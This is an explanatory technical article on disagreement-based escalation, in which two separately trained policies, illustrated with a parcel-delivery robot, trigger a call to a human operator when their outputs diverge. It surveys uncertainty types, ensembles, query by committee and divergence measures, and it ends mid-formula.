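# Disagreement between two learned policies as a signal to call a human operator

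## Two policies, a disagreement score and a person to call

Disagreement-based escalation is a method for deciding when an automated system should hand a decision to a person. Engineers train two policies separately for the same task and run them side by side. One controls the system, and the other only computes what it would do. When their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system stops and calls a human operator. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes almost the same arrangement, with a car's commercial lane-keeping system in control and the researchers' own neural network as the second policy. The researchers needed only the commercial system's output, not access to its inner workings. Much of the method's appeal is that a company can add it to a machine that somebody else built.

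Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from the pavement to the front door. Its makers trained it on a few thousand recordings of people steering such robots up garden paths, and nearly all the doors in those recordings were solid and shut. One delivery is to a workshop that has a curtain of clear plastic strips instead of a door. The policy in control outputs "drive forward", as it would for an open passage. The other policy outputs "stop and put the parcel down", as it would for a closed door. Either could be right. The robot brakes, sends its camera picture to an operator and waits. The operator recognises the curtain, checks that nobody is standing behind it and steers the robot through.

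### What the two policies compute

A policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, distinguish the state, which describes the surroundings completely, from the observation, which may be a single image from a front-facing camera. The robot's state includes anyone standing behind the curtain, but its observation may not. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which an image of a door could come from many different places, each of which may need a different action.

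Many policies return a probability for each action instead of a single action. At the workshop, a policy might assign 0.85 to driving forward, 0.10 to stopping and 0.05 to backing away. The robot then takes the most probable action or samples one according to these probabilities.

Other systems work with Q-values. A Q-value is a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The reward is a number that the designers attach to events, perhaps +1 for a delivered parcel and −5 for a collision. In symbols,

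Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where s is the state, a the action taken now, r₀, r₁ and so on the rewards at successive steps, and E the average over everything that might happen next. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 today, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the shorter path to the door gets the higher Q-value. A system of this kind simply takes the action whose Q-value is highest.

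The robot carries out the primary policy's actions. The second policy was trained separately for the same task, and its actions are used only for comparison.

### The loop

The robot repeats the same few steps many times a minute.

1. The sensors deliver an observation.
2. The software feeds that observation to both policies, and each returns an action, a set of action probabilities or a set of Q-values.
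3. A comparison routine turns the two outputs into one number, the disagreement score. For two steering angles, Fridman and colleagues simply added up the differences over one second. Probabilities need other formulas.
4. The routine compares the score with the threshold, which the engineers chose beforehand.
5. If the score does not exceed the threshold, the robot carries out the primary policy's action and the loop starts again.
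6. If it does, the robot escalates. Escalation means suspending autonomous action and passing the decision to a human operator. Until the operator responds, the robot takes a fallback action, which is a conservative action such as braking or holding still.

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), a robot pauses when its policy's confidence is too low or its situation is too unlike the training examples, but it keeps reading its sensors at every step. If the scene changes so that the readings become familiar again, it resumes without help. The design assumes that the robot can pause safely. That is true of a robot on a garden path but not of a car in the fast lane, so the fallback action has to suit the machine. Fridman and colleagues had their car show a warning and left the driver to decide whether to take the wheel. This is weaker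 than escalation in the sense used here, because the automation kept steering in the meantime.

A low threshold sends the operator every oddly painted door, while a high one sends almost nothing and leaves out some of the cases that needed a person. Singi, He and colleagues (2023) describe this trade-off in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, noting that too few requests for help lead to mistakes and too many overload the expert.

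### Missing knowledge and plain chance

Whether a call is worth making depends on the kind of uncertainty behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare two questions whose possible answers are "head" and "tail": how a coin will land, and what the Swahili word *kichwa* means. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the second. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from missing knowledge and more relevant data would reduce it. More data would not reduce uncertainty about the coin, which is aleatoric because it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task itself.

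Both kinds of uncertainty can be present at once. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of someone who has just been handed a coin that may be biased. A person who has flipped the coin a thousand times has a much better idea of its bias than the newcomer, but neither can know how the next flip will land.

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes epistemic uncertainty in such a policy as uncertainty about which actions the training demonstrations imply in a given situation. The plastic curtain is a clear example, because the recordings contained nothing like it and a hundred new ones that included it would resolve the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises, for instance, when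 the demonstrators did the same job in several valid ways. Some left the parcel to the left of the mat and some to the right, and another thousand recordings would not change that split.

Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to call someone who knows more. An operator may well have encountered plastic curtains before, but there is nothing more to know about whether to pass left or right of the mat, so a call about that would waste the operator's time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the type of uncertainty may not matter when a system must decide immediately, since it has to pick something either way. It matters when the system can refuse or delay the decision, as it does when it calls an operator.

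However, a person can sometimes resolve ambiguity that more training data would not. If two doors at the address both carry the number 2, more data on doors will not help, but the customer can explain which one is right in one sentence. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) gives a robot three options: act when confidence is high, ask the user when several actions seem plausible, and retrain when the policy is not capable of the task. *When to ASK* (2026), in which the helper is a language model, also counts ambiguity as a reason to call, on the ground that general knowledge can break ties. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the two kinds of uncertainty become harder to separate once a system can ask questions, because somebody can then supply the information missing from an unclear request.

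They are right about the blur, but it matters less here than it might seem to. Only the robot is puzzled by the two doors. The customer has the fact it lacks, so for the purpose of the call this is missing knowledge. A call cannot resolve chance that nobody can predict any better than the robot. Even then, a helper may be worth calling for skill alone. In one of Singi and colleagues' simulated worlds, the robot's moves often slip in a random direction and the expert's never do. Handing over beside a trap therefore makes sense, even though the expert has no better idea of where the next slip would lead.

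Kirchhof and colleagues also show that researchers do not agree on what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose training has ruled out all but two candidate models, and one is certain the answer is yes while the other is certain it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many plausible models remain. A third school measures it by distance from the training data and would need to know how much data lay nearby. Disagreement is the natural definition for deciding whether to call an operator, because two candidates that send the robot in opposite directions are a problem even if they are the only two left.

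### Why one policy's confidence is not enough

The primary policy already returns probabilities, so a simpler system could omit the second policy and call the operator whenever the highest probability fell below a threshold such as 0.7.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may give 20% as her best estimate while having hardly any data. A rule that calls the operator only when no outcome's probability reaches 0.7 gets both cases backwards. It triggers a call for the well-founded 50% but not for the poorly supported 20%, because "no rain" then has a probability of 0.8.

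The probabilities describe how spread out the actions are according to one fitted function. They don't measure how many other functions would have fitted the same demonstrations. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that the entropy of a single policy's output, a standard measure of spread, mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Keller and colleagues add that such single-policy scores can still happen to rise where training data are thin. This is useful, but nothing in the design guarantees it.

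A worse problem is that a classifier can be highly confident about inputs far from its training data. Chernova and Veloso describe training examples that form a ring around an empty region, where many classifiers are then most confident. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a more general result for a very common family of neural network classifiers. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear formula in each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a last region and stays there. In that region the score of each class changes at a constant rate along the line, so for almost every direction the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit. The softmax, which is the usual way to convert scores to probabilities,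 then gives a confidence that approaches 1, so no confidence cutoff will catch these inputs. The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, whose pixel values have a ceiling, but Römer and colleagues describe much the same failure in general-purpose robot policies, which in unfamiliar situations tend to act erratically and with confidence instead of asking for help.

A second network has the same flaw and may also assign a probability near 1 to some action when it faces the plastic strips. Comparing the two can still work, because the training data did little to make them favor the same action there.

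### Four outcomes

On each pass through the loop, the policies agree or disagree, and the primary policy is right or wrong. "Agree" here means only that the disagreement score did not exceed the threshold.

| | Primary policy right | Primary policy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Policies agree** | The robot acts correctly | The robot makes a mistake and nobody gets a call |
| **Policies disagree** | The operator gets a needless call | The operator gets a call in time to prevent the mistake |

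The method is meant for the case in the bottom right cell. There, the second policy only has to differ from the primary policy, because the operator makes the decision. It does not have to be correct in that case, or better than the primary policy in general.

The method cannot detect shared errors, in which both policies choose the same wrong action. If both output "drive forward" while a child is sitting behind the curtain, the disagreement score is low and the loop continues without calling the operator. Changing the threshold does not help when the two outputs are identical.

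Disagreement is a false alarm when the primary policy was right, and it takes up the operator's time. This can happen even when neither policy is wrong. For example, if a flowerpot stands in the middle of the path, one policy may go round it on the left and the other on the right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two policies agree at 940 of 1,000 doorways and are right at 930 of them. They disagree at the other 60, where the primary policy is right 45 times and wrong 15 times. Alone, the primary policy makes 25 mistakes. Calling a faultless operator at every disagreement reduces the total to 10, but it takes 60 calls, 45 of them needless. An operator who errs in a quarter of those 60 cases adds 15 mistakes, which brings the total back to 25. Escalation reduces mistakes only if the operator's error rate on the escalated cases is lower than the primary policy's on the same cases.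 Keller and colleagues likewise point out that handing work to any supervisor helps where the supervisor is more likely to succeed, and that a policy would not always have failed in an unfamiliar situation.

Raising the threshold moves cases from the bottom row of the table to the top, which eliminates needless calls but also some useful ones.

### Neither a committee nor a comparison with the driver

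Machine learning has long used ensembles, meaning two or more separately trained models for the same task whose outputs engineers compare or combine. Most often, engineers combine the outputs by voting or averaging to get one answer that is better than most of the individual ones. But an average can be a bad action, as in the flowerpot example, where "left" and "right" average to "straight on". Even a sensible average hides how much the models differed. Disagreement-based escalation uses that difference to decide when to call the operator, and leaves the primary policy's action unblended. One ensemble can do both. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses the average of several networks as the action and the spread among them as a measure of "doubt".

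Menda and colleagues distinguished doubt from "discrepancy", the distance between the learner's action and the human expert's. Zhang and Cho based their rule on discrepancy, letting the primary policy keep control while the squared distance between its steering angle and a reference driver's stays below a threshold. This is a stronger test than comparing two trained policies, because it measures the policy against someone presumed to be right and would expose an error that both policies share. But it needs the driver's action at every moment, which saves the driver no labour. Zhang and Cho therefore trained a further model to predict when the primary policy would stray from the reference, so that the driver need not be asked each time. Using a second policy also avoids constant questions, but that policy can't be presumed to be right.

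## Why separately trained policies differ where data are thin

The second policy cannot be presumed right, but its disagreement with the primary policy still counts as evidence because training data rarely determine a single policy. Suppose the delivery robot has to learn the narrowest gap it may drive through. In its recordings, people drove through every gap of 90 cm or more and stopped at every gap of 60 cm or less, and there were no gaps in between. Any cut-off between 60 and 90 cm fits these data. One training run might produce a cut-off of 68 cm and another 81 cm. Both policies stop at a 50 cm gap and drive through a 100 cm one, as would any policy whose cut-off fits the data, but at 75 cm the first drives through and the second stops.

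Suppose every run lands on a random cut-off between 60 and 90 cm, and let q be the share of possible cut-offs under which the robot drives through at a given width. Two runs then disagree at that width with probability 2q(1 − q), since either may be the one that drives. At 75 cm, q is 0.5 and the runs disagree half the time. At 63 cm, q is 0.1 and they disagree 18% of the time. At 50 cm or 100 cm they never disagree. One new recording at 75 cm would rule out half of the cut-offs and end the disagreement at that width, so this disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty.

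### Query by committee

The gap example is a version of the "high-low game", which *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) used to introduce disagreement as a way of choosing training examples. A teacher who is always right labels any example on request, and the learner should make as few requests as possible. The version space is the set of rules that fit all the answers so far, which in the gap example is the interval from 60 to 90 cm. The best question splits the version space in half, because either answer then eliminates half of the candidates.

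For most models, nobody can calculate where that split lies, because each training run yields only a single point in the version space. Seung and colleagues therefore proposed training a committee of "students", each drawn at random from the version space, and asking the teacher about an input on which the committee splits evenly. With two students, that means asking about any input on which they differ.

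In the high-low game, ten questions that each halve the interval leave about a thousandth of it, while ten random examples leave a sixth on average. More generally, the committee's error falls exponentially with the number of questions, but only in inverse proportion to the number of random examples. Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for the perceptron, a simple classifier that divides its inputs with a flat boundary. Freund, Seung and colleagues later proved in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* that two students are enough for the exponential decrease if the average information gained per question stays above a fixed minimum.

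As a committee becomes better trained, finding an input on which its members disagree takes longer. Seung and colleagues considered this a drawback, but it would suit an engineer who wants to call an operator less often as the policies improve. However, their theory assumed that some student could match the teacher perfectly and that the labels contained no noise, so every disagreement came from too little training data. Those assumptions don't hold for a robot whose demonstrators sometimes passed left of the mat and sometimes right.

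### Policies as draws from a posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior assigns a probability to every candidate rule before any data arrive, and the data update it to a posterior. If the prior is flat and the data are free of noise, the posterior is uniform over the version space and zero outside it. Each student in the committee is then a draw from the posterior, and if two draws often differ on an input, the posterior is still spread out there. Römer and colleagues treat separately trained robot policies as posterior draws and use the average pairwise divergence between them to derive an approximate upper bound on epistemic uncertainty.

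Ordinary training may not produce draws from the posterior. For linear models, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how to get exact draws by adding random noise to the training data and pulling each model's weights towards a different random guess. Deep networks have no equally clean result. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) describes ordinary ensembles of deep networks as lacking a principled Bayesian justification, but *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) cites the argument that these ensembles approximate the posterior's average prediction.

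Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, point out that disagreement between ensemble members comes from uncontrolled randomness and can collapse in some cases. For networks that estimate Q-values, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty estimates in extreme states. Two policies form the smallest possible ensemble. The decision to call an operator can tolerate some of these errors because, as Keller and colleagues observe, a score that understates the uncertainty can still be useful if it ranks situations in the right order, though a correct ranking is not guaranteed.

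### Deep ensembles

Engineers mostly use a method that does not compute the posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks on the same full dataset, each with its own random starting weights and shuffling of the examples, and averaged their predicted probabilities. They recommended five networks by default and called the approach non-Bayesian. The shortcut also works for query by committee. *Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* (2019) replaced exact random draws with training runs from random starts, after checking numerically that the resulting students were reasonably spread out over the version space.

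Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The predictions should be uncertain for every letter, since none of the possible answers is right. The averaged predictions did become less certain as the ensemble grew. But the networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks enough like a 1 that they all made the same mistake.

The method depends on policies trained from different random starts reaching different solutions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks from different random starts with networks saved at different moments of one training run. The saved networks often made similar predictions even when their weights were very different, and only separate starts produced substantially different functions. An engineer therefore can't get a useful second policy by keeping an earlier copy of the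 primary one.

### Ways to make a second policy

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, tested the easiest ways to make two models differ. They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed in one or two respects and counted how often each pair gave different answers on new images. The average error rate was about 34% on a dataset with 10 categories and 68% on one with 100, whichever way they made the pair.

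| What differs within the pair | Disagreement, 10 categories | Disagreement, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training images | 30.2% | 58.8% |
| Random starting weights | 30.7% | 59.5% |
| Training images (no overlap) | 35.4% | 69.8% |
| Training images and starting weights | 34.8% | 69.5% |

Reshuffling the data makes two networks differ nearly as much as a new random start does, and fresh data make them differ more than either. None of these changes brings the networks' errors close to independence. If the errors were independent, two networks that were each wrong on 34% of the 10-category images would disagree on about 45% of them, even if they gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong.

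In this comparison, each network trained on separate data had a full-sized training set, but engineers with a fixed number of demonstrations have to split or resample them. Resampling usually means drawing as many examples as the dataset contains, with repeats allowed, so each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse. A second policy that is weaker because it had less data will disagree with the first more often, but many of the extra disagreements will be its own mistakes.

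Two models tend to disagree more when they are built and trained more differently. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers with a standard one. They counted the images that exactly one model of a pair got right, using only models of similar accuracy so that a weak model could not inflate the count. The count was lowest for pairs that differed only in their random initialization. It was higher with different training settings, higher again with different architectures, and highest with different training objectives or datasets. Models with different architectures were better at different images in no obvious pattern, while models trained on different datasets specialized by subject, with one stronger on man-made things and the other on nature.

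For the same reason, it helps if the policies use different sensors. If low sun blinds the robot's camera, two policies that rely on it may fail together, while the glare would not affect one that uses a laser rangefinder. The car experiment by Fridman and colleagues also paired very different systems, a commercial lane-keeping system and a neural network from different makers. But greater differences between policies can also cause disagreements that don't reflect missing knowledge. For example, if the second policy learned from people in another town who always leave parcels on the left, it will disagree with the primary policy at every mat.

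Pre-training the base model takes most of the resources needed to build a vision-language-action policy. Keller and colleagues list separate pre-training of every member among the drawbacks of an ensemble, and fine-tuning one base twice would avoid it. However, there is reason to expect the resulting policies to be similar. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) recounts an earlier finding that two training runs that are identical at first and then see the data in different orders end up in the same region of solutions. Policies fine-tuned from one base share far more of their training than that, because they have all of their pre-training in common.

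Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of networks, already trained on a large image collection, on photographs of seven kinds of object and tested them on cartoons of the same objects. The networks got 67% of the cartoons wrong but disagreed on only 21%. Pairs trained from scratch got 73% wrong and disagreed on 44%. On sketches, both kinds of pair got more than 70% wrong but disagreed on only about a quarter. When two networks share a base, their disagreement can be far below their error rate, and training them separately from scratch does not reliably narrow the gap.

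### The arithmetic of two policies and of five

Suppose two policies choose independently between one right action and one wrong action, and each picks the right one with probability 0.8. They differ when exactly one of them is right, which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Both are wrong, and therefore agree, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The primary policy is right in half of the disagreements, so half of the calls are false alarms. If the robot has five such policies and calls whenever any of them disagree, it proceeds alone only when all five are right or all five are wrong, which has probability 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33.

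| | Two policies | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Robot calls the operator | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| … although the primary policy is right | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| … and the primary policy is wrong | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| No call, and the primary policy is wrong | 0.04 | 0.0003 |

The second policy catches 80% of the primary policy's mistakes because it is right 80% of the time. Adding three more policies catches nearly all the rest but doubles the number of calls, 70% of which are then needless. Useful and needless calls are evenly split for any two equally accurate policies. If both were right 99% of the time, the robot would call in only 2% of situations, but half of those calls would still be needless. A more accurate second policy increases the share of useful calls. If it were right 95% of the time and the primary policy 80%, five in six calls would be useful.

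All of this assumes that the policies err independently, but the image classifiers above did not. If both policies are still right 80% of the time, but 10% of situations fool every policy trained for the task, as the letter "I" fooled the digit networks, then each policy errs independently in one-ninth of the remaining situations. Both policies are now wrong together with probability 0.11 instead of 0.04, so the second policy catches fewer than half of the primary policy's mistakes. Adding three more policies barely helps, because the probability that all are wrong cannot fall below 0.10, and they would mostly add false alarms. Measurements on a real robot are therefore needed to determine whether a larger ensemble is worthwhile.

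### When average disagreement equals average error

When trained on separate data, the image classifiers disagreed with each other on about 35% of the 10-category images and were wrong on about 34%. Two networks that are each wrong 34% of the time could in principle disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of images. Jiang and colleagues found that the disagreement and error rates were nearly equal across several datasets and network designs, even when both networks had trained on the same images. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an engineer could estimate a policy's error rate from unlabelled recordings alone.

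They also proved that if a very large ensemble of trained networks is calibrated, the average disagreement between two of its networks equals their average error. The ensemble is calibrated if the share of networks giving each answer matches how often that answer is correct. For example, among all the inputs where 70% of the networks answer "open", the door is open 70% of the time.

The proof is short when there are only two possible answers. Among all the doorways where a share q of the networks answers "open", two random networks differ with probability 2q(1 − q), the same formula as for the gaps. By calibration, a fraction q of these doorways are open, and a random network gets them wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are closed, and it gets those wrong with probability q. The average error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Since the error rate equals the disagreement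 rate at every value of q, the two are also equal overall. In a calibrated ensemble, the correct answer is statistically like the answer of one more network, so a network is wrong as often as it disagrees with another network.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) later showed more clearly how much the theorem requires. In its derivation, average disagreement equals the variance of the predictions around the ensemble's average. Twice the error rate equals that variance plus the squared bias, where bias is the distance from the ensemble's average to the truth. Error and disagreement are therefore equal only when the squared bias equals the variance. If all the networks err in the same direction, the bias grows but the disagreement does not, as happened with the cartoons.

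Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that calibration fails where it matters most. They trained 25 networks on the 10-category images and tested them on similar images and on a set from partly different sources. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose on both sets, and it was worse overall on the less familiar one. Jiang and colleagues had proved that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed a certain measure of miscalibration, but that measure was 1.07 for the networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. Error and disagreement rates both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them can never exceed 1, and a bound of 1.07 adds no information.

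Kirsch and Gal also called the reasoning circular. Checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires the correct answers for that data, and anyone who has those can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues concede this in their paper. The objection weakens the explanation more than the observation, because in Kirsch and Gal's experiments the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement. This is encouraging for a method that only needs errors to increase with disagreement. But as Kirsch and Gal also point out, this kind of disagreement mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so part of the rise may come from images that are ambiguous to everyone.

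### From averages to a single decision

The theorem concerns averages over many doorways, but the operator is called about a single one. Suppose a perfectly calibrated ensemble faces 100 doorways, and at each one 70% of the networks answer "open". Then 70 of the doorways are open and 30 are closed, and two random networks disagree with probability 0.42 at each doorway. A random network errs with probability 0.3 at the open doorways and 0.7 at the closed ones, so its average error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, the same as the average disagreement rate. But the networks are equally likely to disagree at the safe, open doorways and the dangerous, closed ones.

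Real networks show the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues report that disagreement exceeds error on a significant fraction of inputs, that error exceeds disagreement on another fraction, and that the two roughly cancel. This cancellation does no harm to an engineer who monitors a whole fleet. If the two policies disagree twice as often on a new housing estate as elsewhere, the engineer has good reason to look at the estate. But the cancellation does not help a single robot at a single door. Where error exceeds disagreement, the robot is more likely to be wrong than to call an operator, and needless calls at other doors do not make up for that.

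## Comparing the action probabilities of two policies

Checking whether two policies chose the same action in a given situation gives only a yes or a no. The probabilities they assign to the actions hold more information. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) gives the example of three classifiers that favour the same answer, two with probability 0.99 and one with only 0.2. Comparing top choices misses this difference, while comparing sampled actions can show disagreement where there is none. If two identical policies each go left of a flowerpot half the time and right the other half, their samples differ in half of all trials.

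Let p(a) be the probability that the primary policy gives action a in the current situation, and q(a) the probability that the second policy gives it. The symbol Σ means a sum over all actions, and ln is the natural logarithm.

### The measures

Total variation adds up the differences in probability and halves the result:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Total variation (TV) runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any event, such as "the robot moves at all". At a TV of 0.10, these probabilities differ by at most ten percentage points for any event. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that TV also measures how easily an observer could tell the policies apart. If a coin flip decides which policy acts and the observer sees one action, the best possible guess about which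 policy acted is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, or 55% in this example. Some papers, including *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018), leave out the factor of ½ in the definition, so a threshold copied from them may need halving.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)]

KL(p‖q) is the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under p and its probability under q, with actions sampled from p. It is 0 only when the policies are identical, and it has no upper limit. If an action that p might take has zero probability under q, the ratio is infinite and so is the divergence. KL(q‖p) swaps the roles of p and q and usually has a different value. The sum J(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) is symmetric but can still be infinite.

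The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each policy with their average, m(a) = ½[p(a) + q(a)]:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The average gives every action at least half the probability that either policy gives it, so no ratio can exceed 2 and the score cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which make the limit 1.

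The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a)))

The Hellinger distance also runs from 0 to 1. Taking square roots enlarges differences between small probabilities, but much less than the ratios in KL do. When choices are made one after another and independently, the sum Σ √(p(a) q(a)) for the whole sequence is the product of the sums for each choice, which makes the distance convenient for rules that accumulate disagreement over time.

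### Three pairs of policies

| | Mild difference | Opposed | Rare action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary policy, p | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.999, 0.001) |
| Second policy, q | (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.049 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.023 | 4.45 | 0.046 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.024 | 4.45 | 0.148 |
| Symmetric sum | 0.047 | 8.89 | 0.194 |
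| Jensen–Shannon | 0.006 | 0.630 | 0.016 |
| Hellinger | 0.076 | 0.890 | 0.137 |

Every measure gives the opposed pair by far the highest score, but the measures rank the other two pairs differently. Total variation scores the rare-action pair below the mild pair, while KL in both directions, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger score it above. The rare-action pair's probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05 are only about five percentage points apart, but one is 50 times the other, whereas the largest ratio in the mild pair is 1.5.

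Suppose the rare action is swerving into the road, and the robot samples an action at every step. At a probability of 0.001 per step, it has a 2% chance of swerving at least once in 20 steps. At 0.05 per step, the chance is 64%. A threshold of 0.08 on total variation would trigger a call for the mild pair but not for this one, and a threshold of 0.03 on KL(p‖q) would do the reverse. KL is the better choice here, but only because the rare action is dangerous. If the rare action were ringing the doorbell twice, the call would waste the operator's time. None of the formulas accounts for how harmful an action is. Engineers can set a separate limit on the gap between the two policies' probabilities for each action they know is dangerous, but this does not cover dangers they did not list. If the robot always takes its most probable action, both policies keep it on the path and the gap has no immediate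 effect.

The order of the policies also matters. If the primary policy gives swerving a probability of 0.05 and the second policy gives it 0.001, KL with the primary policy first is 0.148. If those probabilities are swapped, it is 0.046. Putting the primary policy first therefore suits an engineer who worries about what the robot might do. The opposite order is better for something the robot might fail to do. If the second policy gives braking a probability of 0.05 and the primary policy gives it 0.001, KL reaches 0.148 only with the second policy first. The symmetric sum covers both problems but doesn't indicate which one caused the alarm.

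*CoE* (2026) argues more generally for asymmetric scores, because symmetric ones understate how far a confident outlier is from the rest of a group. Of four measures tested with two language models on 200 trivia questions, KL divergence from each model to the group's average improved accuracy the most. The test was small, and the argument is weaker for two equally weighted policies, because the mean of their two divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric.

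### What one score guarantees about another

Pinsker's inequality limits total variation in terms of KL:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2)

If the robot acts only while KL is below 0.02, the two policies' probabilities for any event therefore differ by less than ten percentage points. Once KL reaches 2, the inequality gives no information because its right-hand side is at least 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) refers to a better bound for that range, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). For the opposed pair, this bound is 0.994, close to the true TV of 0.97.

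*Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (2012) notes that a small total variation distance does not, in general, guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose one policy assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to two actions, while the other policy's probability for the second action falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, then to one in a trillion. Total variation stays at about 0.05, but KL from the first policy to the other rises from 0.15 to 0.49 and then to 1.18. The smaller probabilities may reflect only how long the network was trained.

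### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A steering angle has no short list of values to sum over. Many policies instead output the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For one such angle, KL has an exact formula:

KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]/(2σ₂²) − ½

For an action with d components, where C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices, it becomes

KL = ½[tr(C₂⁻¹C₁) + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀC₂⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁) − d + ln(det C₂/det C₁)].

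If both policies have the same fixed standard deviation σ in every component, the trace equals d and cancels the −d, and the logarithm is zero. All that remains is

KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/(2σ²),

the squared distance between the two mean actions, divided by a constant. For such policies, ranking situations by the distance between mean actions gives the same order as ranking them by KL. Keller and colleagues include a plain action distance among their scores for robot policies.

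Because of the scaling by σ², the same gap between mean steering angles counts for more when the policies are precise. A 3° gap gives a KL of 0.5 if σ is 3°, and 4.5 if σ is 1°. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training robot arms from human corrections. It lets the learned action differ from the average human action by up to a fixed multiple of the human standard deviation in that state, so the arm must stay closer to the human action where people acted more consistently. This rule limits training and does not raise alarms, but an alarm could use the same scale.

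The distance between two policies' mean actions can be zero even when the policies disagree. Suppose one policy steers 30° left or 30° right of the flowerpot with equal probability, and the other always drives straight at it. Both have a mean steering angle of zero. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) therefore uses variance between means as a proxy for mutual information, the measure described next, only when the outputs are close to Gaussian with roughly constant variance.

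### The link to missing knowledge

Return to the observer who sees an action without knowing which policy produced it. Mutual information is the average amount that the action reveals about the policy. Identical policies reveal nothing. If they have no action in common, every action settles the matter, and the observer gains the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is worth ln 2. With entropy H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) as the measure of spread,

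I(action; policy) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)].

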